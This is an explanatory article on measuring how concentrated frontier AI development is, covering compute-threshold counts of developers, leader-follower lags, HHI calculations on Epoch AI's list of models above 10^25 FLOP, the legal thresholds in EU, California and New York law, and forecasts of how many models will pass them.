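# Counts of Frontier AI Developers and Gaps Between Leader and Followers as Measures of Concentration

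## Capability concentration and three ways to measure it

Capability concentration is the degree to which a small number of organisations make and control the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It would be close to its maximum if only one company could build the best systems, and low if fifty unconnected organisations could each build something nearly as good. Policymakers and forecasters care about it because a very capable system might give whoever controls it an advantage in business, war or politics. Nobody can observe concentration directly, so in practice people use three figures: how many developers have trained a model using more than a given amount of computing, how many months the followers trail the leader, and how far apart the top models are on a leaderboard.

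Wealth, market share and political power often, but not always, go together with capability concentration. A chipmaker can take most of an industry's profit without training a leading model. A company can sell a popular chatbot that runs on a model rented from another company. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, a survey for the research group Epoch AI, could not tell whether Microsoft's Azure chatbots ran on a Microsoft model or on OpenAI's GPT-4. A government can have great power over AI through export rules or licences without having built any.

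### Models, compute and the frontier

In this context, a model is a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer adjusts by training it on data. A developer is an organisation that trains its own large model from scratch, so a firm that only adapts or hosts another organisation's model does not count.

Researchers count the arithmetic used to train a model in floating point operations, or FLOP, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Ten thousand chips, each running continuously at a quadrillion operations a second, would take just under 12 days to perform 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) and about 116 days to perform 10^26. Rahman and colleagues estimate that a 10^23 FLOP training run cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more at late-2023 prices, so a 10^25 FLOP run would have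 cost tens of millions.

Compute is an input, and developers keep finding ways to use it more efficiently. The think tank CNAS estimated in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance was halving every eight to nine months for language models. At that rate, matching the performance of a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would take at most one-sixteenth as much compute three years later. Two models trained years apart with the same compute can therefore differ greatly in ability.

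Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Others keep the weights private, and outsiders can use these closed models only through the developer's service or a licensed partner's. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues found that 38 of the 81 models they had confirmed were trained with more than 10^23 FLOP were downloadable, though the largest of the 38, Falcon-180B, used only about a fifth as much compute as GPT-4.

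The frontier is the best capability that any publicly available model has reached by a given date. It moves whenever a better model comes out. Legislators instead define a "frontier model" by a fixed amount of training compute, so a model that meets the threshold still counts as one after much better models come out.

### A count, a lag and a gap

The simplest measure is a count of the models above a chosen compute threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites Epoch AI estimates that about 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 FLOP by April 2025, and 2 had passed 10^26. The count therefore depends heavily on the threshold. It also never falls if the threshold is fixed, because models that have passed it remain in the count.

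A lag measures the gap between leader and follower in time. Suppose a follower releases a model in June that is as good as the one the leader released the previous December. The backward-looking lag is six months. The forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's June level, which nobody knows until it happens. If the follower is falling further behind, the forward-looking lag is longer. Measuring either lag requires putting very different models on one scale, which Epoch AI does by combining results from many benchmarks (standardised tests).

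A score gap is the difference in points between the leader and the nearest follower on one date. If the best model gets 80% on a test and the best model from any other developer gets 74%, the gap is six points. Whether that is a lot depends on how fast the top score is rising. The follower is two months behind if the top score is rising by three points a month, but a year behind if it is rising by half a point a month.

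### Shares, the HHI and the effective number

A count gives the same weight to the largest firm and one that barely qualifies. Economists studying ordinary markets commonly use three measures to address this problem. The top-n share is the combined share of the n largest firms. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of every firm's squared percentage share, so large firms weigh much more than small ones. It ranges from near 0 for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. The effective number, 10,000 divided by the HHI, is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same HHI, since n equal firms each have a share of 100/n and their HHI is n × (100/n)² = 10,000/n.

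Here are two invented markets with five firms each:

| | Five equal firms | One firm with 80%, four with 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Count | 5 | 5 |
| Share of the top firm | 20% | 80% |
| Share of the top three | 60% | 90% |
| HHI | 5 × 20² = 2,000 | 80² + 4 × 5² = 6,500 |
| Effective number | 5 | about 1.5 |

Both markets have the same count, but the second is much closer to a monopoly. The top-n share can also be misleading. Three firms with 30% each and a fourth with 10% also have a top-three share of 90%, yet their HHI is only 2,800.

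These tools are hard to apply to AI capability because they are calculated from shares of a total. Unlike revenue, users, chips or training compute, capability cannot be added up across developers and divided into shares. Two models that each score 80 on a test do not make one that scores 160, so no developer has a "share" of capability in the sense the HHI formula requires. Any HHI for AI therefore measures the concentration of something related to capability, such as revenue or compute.

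Kumar and Manning use training compute to calculate the "largest model share", the fraction of a year's training compute across released models that went into the biggest one. In Epoch AI's database of notable models, GPT-3 accounted for 46% in 2020 and Google's Minerva for 15% in 2022. Kumar and Manning treat this share as a rough sign of concentration among developers working at the largest scale. At 50%, at most two developers could have trained a model that big, while at 5%, up to twenty could have.

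That is a loose upper bound on the effective number of developers. Suppose each developer trained one model and the largest took half the compute. The HHI would be 5,000 and the effective number two if a single rival took the other half, but barely above 2,500 and close to four if many tiny projects shared it. The database also omits models that are not notable, which raises the largest model's measured share. A developer that trained several big models in one year would hold more of the total than its largest run suggests.

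### Where the 10^25 and 10^26 lines come from

Most counts use one of two thresholds, both of which come from law. The lower one is in *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's page for the article, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models "with systemic risk". The Commission can also place a model in that class by its own decision, and is responsible for amending the threshold when technology makes that necessary. The Commission's page for *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, explains that compute was "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" when the law came in, and that the threshold was an initial one. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Obligations Under AI Act* uses a still lower threshold,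 10^23 FLOP, as a test of whether a language-generating model is general-purpose at all.

The American states use a threshold of 10^26 training operations. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The enacted text, reproduced in the AGORA archive as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model (roughly, a general-purpose one) trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who has trained or started to train one is a frontier developer and must report serious safety incidents and publish basic information when releasing a model. Developers with revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates, must also publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk". The statute defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from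 a single incident in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its controllers.

New York's legislators rewrote their own law in 2026 to match. The New York State Senate's bill text for the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same threshold, revenue test and definition of catastrophic risk. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed with a law that its governor signed in July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). It keeps the 10^26 threshold and adds yearly independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. South Korea also uses 10^26 for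 safety duties, but only together with other criteria, including that the system represents the state of the art, as ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains.

All these legislators wanted to find models that might be dangerous, not to measure concentration. California's findings mention competition only once, as something that greater transparency might help. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework used the 10^26 threshold for a different purpose. Kumar and Manning write that it placed controls on models above the threshold to keep the United States and its allies ahead. That aim concerns which countries lead rather than how many developers there are.

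These thresholds have three complications when used for other purposes. First, they don't rise automatically as training compute grows. Kumar and Manning cite growth of four to five times a year, at which pace the largest runs grow tenfold in about a year and a half, so a threshold that only the leaders once crossed soon covers ordinary developers too. Second, governments can change them. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state's definitions, so "above 10^26 FLOP" and "above California's threshold" may one day mean different things. Third, the EU and California count compute differently. The EU's total includes compute used to generate synthetic training data, which California's text does not mention, though both include fine-tuning, the further training that follows the main run.

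### From a figure to a worry about power

People who quote a developer count or a lag are usually worried about power. Their argument starts from the observation that few models are this good and makes four inferences, each of which can fail. It infers that few developers can make such models, that few independent parties therefore control them, that few can therefore put the capability to use, and that those few therefore gain power over everyone else.

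A count above a compute threshold starts with models, which must then be grouped by developer because one organisation can release many. By April 2024, Meta alone had released a dozen downloadable models above 10^23 FLOP. Without grouping, the count would overstate the number of developers, but it can also be too low because developers may keep large models secret. Rahman and colleagues did not try to establish how many organisations were capable of making a large model.

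Separate developers may not be independent. The same survey listed Google and DeepMind separately among the leading organisations, although Google had owned DeepMind since 2014. In the hypothetical market of five equal firms, putting two of them under one owner raises the HHI from 2,000 to 2,800 and lowers the effective number from five to about three and a half, while a list of names still has five entries. Shared investors or a shared cloud supplier can tie developers together more loosely, and there is no formula for how much to reduce the count in those cases. Open weights have the opposite effect, because thousands of people can run and modify one developer's model without asking permission.

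Lags and score gaps measure capability, a later step in the chain, but they do not show who owns the models. The top two models on a leaderboard can be a point apart and belong to the same parent company. These measures also do not capture *usable* capability. A test result describes what a model does under test conditions, and an organisation with a strong model may still lack the chips to run it for many users, or may decide not to release it.

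None of the three measures captures power, and the same lag can support opposite conclusions about it. CNAS expected rising costs to produce an oligopoly at the frontier, but it also expected any given capability to spread quickly, because the cost of training a model to a fixed level was falling about a thousandfold in five years. It projected that even developers cut off from new chips would be only two to three years behind if better training methods stayed widely available. If the concern is a fixed ability, such as expert help with a biological weapon, that lag means many people will soon have it. But in a contest where being ahead is what counts, such as attack and defence in computer networks, two years could be decisive, and perhaps even a few months.

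## Epoch AI's count of models trained above 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI publishes a list of models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The list had 33 models in mid-2025. According to the list, only the compute figure for Inflection-2 came from a direct announcement by the developer. Epoch AI's researchers estimated the rest, sometimes from detailed technical papers and sometimes from little more than the quality of a model's output.

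### Finding the models

Epoch AI searched recent releases from leading developers, the top of benchmark tables and leaderboards, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share open-weight models. It reviewed recent releases exhaustively for seven companies with enough chips for very large training runs: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, NVIDIA and ByteDance. It checked other organisations only briefly. Microsoft has no model on the resulting list despite having enough chips, while Anthropic, which was not one of the seven, has five.

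To find models from lesser-known developers, the researchers looked at test scores. They took three early models that they believed were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra), found the lowest score among them on common tests, and examined any other model that matched it. The tests included MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. For Chinese models, they also used two China-focused leaderboards and set a lower bar, examining any model that beat models trained with just under 10^25 FLOP, such as Llama 3 70B.

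A filter like this can miss a large model that does badly on tests or whose developer publishes no scores. Rahman and colleagues' wider 2024 search, for models above 10^23 FLOP, gives some idea of how many models are hard to find or verify. They ran AI keywords through search engines in 15 languages and read the top 100 results for each. Chinese-language media were among the most useful sources and mentioned many large models that the team had never heard of. The team confirmed 81 models above the threshold and found another 86 that might have been above it, but whose developers had disclosed too little to tell.

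### Estimating the compute

Training compute is simple to estimate when a developer has published the sizes of its model and training data. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the data. Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times the product of these two numbers is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure on the list.

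A second method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice, and the length of the training run. For example, 20,000 chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of it for 30 days, would perform about 2 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI used this method for GPT-4, and for xAI's Grok models it combined hardware and training time with public statements by the company and Elon Musk. Training cost can also be used to estimate compute. For Mistral Large, the researchers divided the reported cost by the rental price of chips. Estimates from cost can be very imprecise. Anthropic's comment that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" led to a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, which covers almost the whole gap between the two legal thresholds.

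If a developer discloses none of this, the researchers estimate the model's training compute from its benchmark scores. They collect scores for models whose compute they know and, for each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve that relates compute to score. They then read off the compute that corresponds to the score of the model with undisclosed compute. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks.

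This method can overestimate training compute, because a better training recipe can produce the same score with less. The researchers partly allowed for this by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. They didn't use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because training methods had improved since the comparison models came out and the estimate would probably have been too high. They also left out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do extra computation while answering and so may score better than their training compute would suggest.

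To test the method, the researchers removed models with known compute from the data and tried to recover their figures. The estimates were wrong by an average factor of 2.2, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. The size of an error matters less to a count above a fixed threshold than how often errors put a model on the wrong side of it. This happened in two of the seven comparisons that Epoch AI published. The method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, which took 7.9 × 10^24, and 2.0 × 10^25 for a Llama 3 model that took 6.3 × 10^24. Both errors would have wrongly added a model to the list.

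Seven figures on the list come mainly from this method. If all seven were too high by a factor of 2.2, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro would fall below 10^25 FLOP and GPT-4 Turbo would be exactly at it. All three developers would still have other models above the threshold. An error about one model often doesn't change the number of developers, which is one advantage of counting developers instead of models.

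Some entries depend on judgement alone. Inflection said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, below the threshold. The researchers listed it at 1.0 × 10^25 anyway, because it beat Inflection-2 on a range of tests and they assumed it had used at least as much compute. For video generators, they compared output quality with that of Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 looked better, and both companies had plenty of chips, so the researchers listed both models without a compute figure.

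### How certain the list is

Epoch AI labels nine of the 33 entries high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative. Its main database defines similar labels. A "Confident" figure should be within a factor of three of the true value, a "Likely" one within a factor of ten, and a "Speculative" one within a factor of thirty. If "high-precision" means the same as "Confident", then even Huawei's Pangu Ultra, a high-precision entry at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, could have taken as little as about 4 × 10^24.

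The nine high-precision entries come from seven developers: ByteDance, Huawei, Inflection, Meta, NVIDIA, xAI and Zhipu (the Chinese company behind the GLM models). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have none, so a count of only well-documented models would leave out three of the world's most important developers.

Another 22 models are probably below the line, but the researchers could not confidently rule them out. The true number of publicly disclosed models above the line could therefore be well over 33, or somewhat under it if several of the estimates are too high. One of the 22 is the video generator Kling. Counting Kling would add a developer, because its maker, the Chinese company Kuaishou, has no model on the main list. Another is Seedance, made by ByteDance, which is already on the list.

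### From 33 models to 12 developers

Epoch AI's page lists models but does not total them by developer, so the following table groups them that way. The compute columns are sums over the 25 models that have a compute figure.

| Developer | Models | Models with a compute figure | Total stated compute (10^25 FLOP) | Share of stated compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 4 | 14.5 | 12% |
| Google | 6 | 2 | 6.6 | 5% |
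| Anthropic | 5 | 5 | 28.6 | 23% |
| xAI | 2 | 2 | 49.0 | 39% |
| Meta | 2 | 2 | 9.0 | 7% |
| Zhipu | 2 | 2 | 4.8 | 4% |
| Mistral | 2 | 2 | 3.2 | 3% |
| Inflection | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2% |
| ByteDance | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2% |
| NVIDIA | 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 1% |
| Aramco | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1% |
| Huawei | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1% |
| Total | 33 | 25 | 124.2 | 100% |

The 33 models come from 12 developers, assuming that each company is independent of the others. If every model counts equally, the squares of the developers' model counts add up to 64 + 36 + 25 + (5 × 4) + (4 × 1) = 149. Dividing by 33² and multiplying by 10,000 gives an HHI of 1,368, which is equivalent to an effective number of 7.3 developers.

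This HHI measures who has released the most large models, which is only loosely related to who has the best ones. A company that releases three similar models in a year gets three times the weight of a company that puts all its effort into one.

Weighting by compute avoids that problem but creates a bigger one, because models without a compute estimate count as zero. These include four of OpenAI's eight models and four of Google's six. With this weighting, the HHI rises to about 2,340 and the effective number falls to 4.3. xAI is far ahead at 39%, nearly all of it from one model, Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. If each of the eight OpenAI and Google models without estimates had taken 10^26 FLOP, OpenAI would come first with 27%, ahead of xAI with 24% and Google with 23%. xAI's first place therefore mostly reflects which companies have left enough evidence for an estimate.

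Only two models remain at the 10^26 FLOP threshold, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, each from a different developer. Even this count is uncertain, because the entry for Claude Opus 4 is speculative and its range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP includes the threshold.

### The count a year later

The 2025 list is a snapshot of a database that Epoch AI keeps updating. It runs an automated search for new models every week and aims to add major ones within two weeks of release. Epoch AI also published more recent figures, with data to June 2026, alongside its analysis of how long each leading model stayed in first place. These figures cover only models with benchmark results, so they omit some models on the 2025 list, including those from Huawei, NVIDIA and Aramco.

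In that table, 12 models from six developers have a compute figure of 10^25 FLOP or more: three each from OpenAI and xAI, two each from Anthropic and Mistral, and one each from Meta and Alibaba. The newer table covers a different set of models, and many of the largest have no compute figure, so the drop from 33 to 12 does not mean that fewer models have passed the threshold. Google, for instance, has no model with a figure above the threshold, though it had six on the 2025 list.

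Three of the 12 were new since mid-2025: OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Adding them to the old list would give at least 36 models and 13 developers, if all the earlier entries were correct.

Epoch AI has changed some of its earlier estimates. It now puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, about six times the estimate on the 2025 list, and has lowered Grok-3 to 3.5 × 10^26. It no longer gives an estimate for Claude Opus 4. With only the two revised figures changed in the 2025 list, OpenAI has the largest share of compute at 32%, ahead of xAI at 26%. There are still two developers at 10^26, but OpenAI has replaced Anthropic alongside xAI because of the changes to the GPT-4.5 and Claude Opus 4 estimates.

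Estimates for the newest models are also becoming scarce. In the second half of 2026, Epoch AI's summary of its findings still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The same summary says that training compute for leading language models grows about fivefold a year, which would imply a run of around 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026. A developer may have done such a run and kept the details private, or developers may have used their chips for other things. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that companies were putting a lot of compute into experiments to find better training methods, and that Grok 4 did not seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. If so, ranking models by the size of their training runs is a less reliable guide to capability than it used to be.

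### Departed developers, unfinished models and variants

Because the list is cumulative, a model stays on it whatever happens to its developer. Inflection is the clearest example. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of the company's founders and most of its staff, and Inflection turned to selling AI services to businesses. A measure of concentration should reflect a talented team's move to a much larger company, but Inflection still accounts for two of the 33 models and one of the 12 developers. Without it, the list would have 11 developers and the effective number would fall from 7.3 to 6.6.

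Llama 4 Behemoth, by contrast, went on the list too early. Epoch AI estimated its compute from the size and data Meta had announced, and noted that the model was "still in training". The list covers models that developers have publicly disclosed, whether or not they have released them. Epoch AI's June 2026 table does not include Behemoth, and the newest Meta model in it is Muse Spark. Removing Behemoth from the list would leave 32 models and the same 12 developers, since Meta also has Llama 3.1-405B. But if a company's only model this large had been announced and not released, including it would add a developer to the count.

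Variants are a third difficulty. Developers often release several models built on one compute-intensive base model, and counting each one would inflate the totals of developers that update often. Epoch AI does not count variants separately, so the many adapted versions of Llama 3.1-405B do not add to its count. This follows early discussion of the EU's law, which suggested that regulators would treat an adapted model as new only if the adaptation significantly changed the level of risk.

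The rule is hard to apply when a developer doesn't reveal what a model is built on. The list includes OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 on the grounds that each probably started from a base model at least as good as GPT-4o. If that base was GPT-4o, the rule would exclude both, and OpenAI would have six models instead of eight. The June 2026 table also has five dated versions of GPT-4o. Listing each separately would give OpenAI 12 models out of 37 and reduce the effective number from 7.3 to 6.0. The number of developers would be 12 in every case, so for measuring concentration with these data it is a better choice than an HHI based on model counts, although it is crude.

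Other organisations' charts have similar problems. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* uses Epoch AI's data on models above 10^23 FLOP and counts each model once for every country where its authors' institutions are based. A model developed jointly by researchers at American and Chinese institutions adds one to each country's total, so the national totals can sum to more than the number of models.

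### Whether a count that only rises can show concentration

The cumulative count records how many developers have ever trained a model above 10^25 FLOP, so it doesn't show how many are still competing. If 11 of the 12 developers stopped training large models tomorrow, the count would still be 12, and it would rise to 13 when a newcomer crossed the threshold. Only corrections to the estimates can lower it.

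An active count would include only developers that have recently released a model above 10^25 FLOP, say in the past 12 months. It can fall, which is a clear improvement, but it depends entirely on the newest models, whose compute is the hardest to find. Among models with a known compute figure, Epoch AI's table shows three active developers for the year to June 2026 (xAI, OpenAI and Alibaba) but none for the first half of 2026 alone. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in those six months, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none of the three has a compute figure. An active count only makes sense if somebody judges that such models are above the threshold without a compute figure, as Epoch AI did for eight models in 2025.

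Another option is a moving threshold. Epoch AI's database defines "frontier models" as those that were in the top ten by training compute when they were released. There are always about ten models near the top, so counting them is uninformative, but the number of developers behind them can change. On the mid-2025 list, the ten largest models with a compute figure came from six developers.

A threshold set at one-tenth of the largest known run works in much the same way. In mid-2025 that threshold was 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and six models exceeded it, from five developers: xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Meta qualified only through the unfinished Behemoth. Epoch AI now tracks the chip use of the same five as "the leading AI developers", and five is a reasonable reading of the "handful of companies and research labs" that Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* described in November 2026 as building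 the most powerful systems. This agreement suggests that a moving threshold is closer than the full list of 12 to what people mean by concentration. But it still depends on what developers disclose. The same calculation on the June 2026 table leaves only OpenAI and xAI, because there are no figures for Google's leading models or Anthropic's recent ones.

The cumulative count gives some information about entry. A steady flow of new developers crossing the line would be evidence that large-scale training was not closed to outsiders, and a long period with no newcomers would be a reason to worry. But a pause could also mean that capable developers no longer need so much compute, or that they have stopped publishing details. Alibaba was the only newcomer in the June 2026 table. Epoch AI estimates that V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just 3% below the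 line. DeepSeek is therefore not counted, but Epoch AI labels the estimate "Likely", which allows for an error of a factor of ten, so nobody outside the company can be confident that the model was below the line.

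## Two forecasts of how many models will pass the thresholds

In spring 2025, two groups of researchers forecast how many models would pass the legal thresholds. In April, Kumar and Manning published central estimates of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. In May, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gave a central projection of about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. In both forecasts the count grows by more each year. It would rise steeply even if only one or two companies could afford the largest training runs, so this growth is not enough to show that large-scale AI development is about to spread to many more organisations.

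### Kumar and Manning's method

Kumar and Manning began with the total compute used for AI, which they expected to grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year. They assigned around 40% of it to training and the rest to other uses, such as running models for customers. They spread the training compute over models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. They then divided the compute in each size band by the size of a typical model in that band to get the number of models, and added up the bands above a threshold to get the count.

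Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI uses 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP in some year, of which 40%, or 6 × 10^27, goes to training. The largest model takes a sixth of that, 10^27 FLOP. If models between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP take 5 × 10^27 in total and average 3.3 × 10^26 each, there are 15 of them. If models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP take 8 × 10^26 in total and average 3.2 × 10^25 each, there are 25. The year therefore adds 15 models to the count above 10^26 and 40 to the count above 10^25.

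The "sixth" in this example is the largest model share, which Kumar and Manning use as a rough sign of concentration. It sets the top of the size range. If total training compute stayed at 6 × 10^27 FLOP, a 50% share would mean a largest model of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, with enough compute left for only one more of that size. A 5% share would mean a largest model of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, with enough left for 19 more.

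All these inputs are uncertain, so the forecast has wide ranges. Kumar and Manning's 90% intervals for the end of 2028 are 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26.

### Epoch AI's method

Epoch AI started with the largest training run instead of the total. It multiplied hardware spending for that run by computing speed per dollar and by the run's length. At the start of 2025, a leading cluster of chips cost roughly $3 billion. That would buy about 83,000 chips at $36,000 each, the middle of Epoch AI's range for an NVIDIA H100 with its share of the server and networking. If each chip ran for 100 days at 40% of a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, the cluster would perform about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's current estimate of 3.5 × 10^26 for Grok-3.

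The second step was to estimate how other models compare with the largest. From 2010 to 2024, a few models clustered near the top and many more were far smaller. Epoch AI adjusted this pattern to fit an assumed number of models near the top. It then projected how many notable models developers would release each year. A notable model is one that advanced the state of the art, attracted many citations or users, cost a lot to train, or has historical importance. For each year, Epoch AI drew the projected number of models at random from the adjusted pattern and counted those above each threshold.

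Epoch AI ran the calculation for a median scenario, which mostly continues past trends, and for two more extreme ones:

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost for the largest run in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models in 2030 with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
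| Total models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Total models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Epoch AI built the conservative and aggressive scenarios from combinations of inputs that would give very low or very high counts, so they are not the ends of a probability range. It called the conservative combination plausible but not necessarily likely. The aggressive scenario would need about 700 gigawatts of power for training in 2030, while typical projections for all AI data centres that year are around 100 gigawatts. Epoch AI had already cut its hardware figures to make the power demand more realistic, by about a third in the median scenario and by half in the aggressive one.

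Epoch AI's central estimate is about a year ahead of Kumar and Manning's. Epoch AI's median scenario reaches 80 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2028, while Kumar and Manning reach 81 at the end of that year. If Epoch AI's count grew at a constant percentage rate between its 2028 and 2030 figures, it would be about 140 at the end of 2028, near the top of Kumar and Manning's range.

### Models near the largest run

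Of the forecast's inputs, the number of models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute bears most directly on concentration. Epoch AI's median figure for 2030 is 11 such models, based on growth of 11% a year since 2010, which implies six or seven in 2025. That trend is weak, so for the conservative scenario Epoch AI used the historical median of three a year and imagined that only one or two developers would keep paying for the largest runs.

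The aggressive figure of 56 depends more on judgement. It is 18% of that scenario's 310 notable models, a share Epoch AI chose mainly to match an earlier staff forecast. In July 2024, its staff estimated how many models would be above 10^26 FLOP by 2026. Their high estimates, which they thought had only a 10% chance of being exceeded, averaged 25.

In Epoch AI's median scenario, all the training runs in a year together use about five times as much compute as the largest one, which implies a largest model share of about 20%. By Kumar and Manning's reasoning, at most five developers could then train at the top scale.

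In an article about companies trying to keep up with the leaders, Epoch AI noted that Anthropic had spent over ten times as much on compute in a year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A company with less compute can run fewer experiments, train smaller models and serve fewer customers, although it can partly make up for this by working more efficiently.

### Fixed and moving thresholds

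A fixed threshold captures more models every year because training runs keep growing. Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold, set at one-tenth of the largest run to date, and expected it to capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028.

The earlier invented example shows why the two behave so differently. Suppose there are also 40 models between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and all training runs then become ten times larger, which takes about 20 months at a growth rate of 4.1 times a year. The number of models in each band defined relative to the largest model stays the same.

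| Threshold | New models in the first year | New models in a year after tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 40 | 80 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 15 | 40 |
| Above one-tenth of the largest run | 15 | 15 |

In this example, the yearly number of models above 10^26 FLOP has more than doubled because models that used to fall short now pass. Concentration has not changed, since the same number of models are close to the leader and the same share of compute goes into the biggest one.

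In Epoch AI's conservative scenario, only three models a year are near the top and perhaps one or two developers can train them, yet the total above 10^26 FLOP still reaches 61 by 2030. In Epoch AI's sensitivity tests, the assumed number of models near the top had a large effect on this total in the first few years but very little by 2030, when 10^26 FLOP would be average for a notable model. By then, the count would be almost no help in judging how many developers could compete with the leader.

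The rising count is a practical problem for regulators. The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents California's yearly review of its definitions as a response to this "scope creep". Epoch AI's figures could understate the workload, because models well below the frontier are often not notable. In 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 were notable, and 84 of those had a specific compute estimate.

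A moving threshold is better for measuring concentration, since the number of models above it falls if one developer pulls far ahead and rises if others catch up. But the forecast is steady at 14 to 16 models a year because Kumar and Manning carried the 2017–2023 pattern forward, so it isn't evidence that concentration will stay the same. If the largest model share halved while the pattern and the total compute stayed the same, every model would be half as large and twice as many would be close in size to the largest.

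Both forecasts count models, not developers. Fifteen models near the top could come from fifteen companies or from three companies releasing five each. Epoch AI listed forecasting the number of developers among its priorities for future work.

### The forecasts against the record

Epoch AI tested part of its method on past data. Using only data up to 2022, it predicted how many models would pass four high thresholds in 2024, and was off by five models on average. Using data up to 2019, it was off by 8.5. An error of five is large when the forecast for a year is only ten or twenty. The test extrapolated training compute directly from its past trend, so it did not check the assumptions about hardware spending.

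The forecast's median scenario had about ten models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2026. Epoch AI's current estimates put only Grok-3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 clearly above that line, and all three came out by July 2025. In Epoch's June 2026 table of models with benchmark results, only OpenAI and xAI had any models above 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and each had just three with a figure above 10^25. Even counting all six, the total would be short of ten, and far short of the 30 projected for January 2027.

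Even the count of three depends on what qualifies as a separate model. Epoch AI's forecast counts only new training runs, so it treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built by training V3 further, as one model. If xAI built Grok 4 on Grok-3 in the same way, the count falls to two. European guidelines instead treat a modified model as distinct if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. Grok 4's estimated training compute is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP higher than Grok-3's, a difference equal to 43% of Grok-3's total, so Grok 4 would count separately under that rule.

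Part of the shortfall is real, because at least one leading developer did not scale up as expected. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI built GPT-5 on a smaller model and put more effort into post-training, the training that follows the main run. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before, and the publication Transformer calculated that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue the trend. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI had been disappointed to find GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

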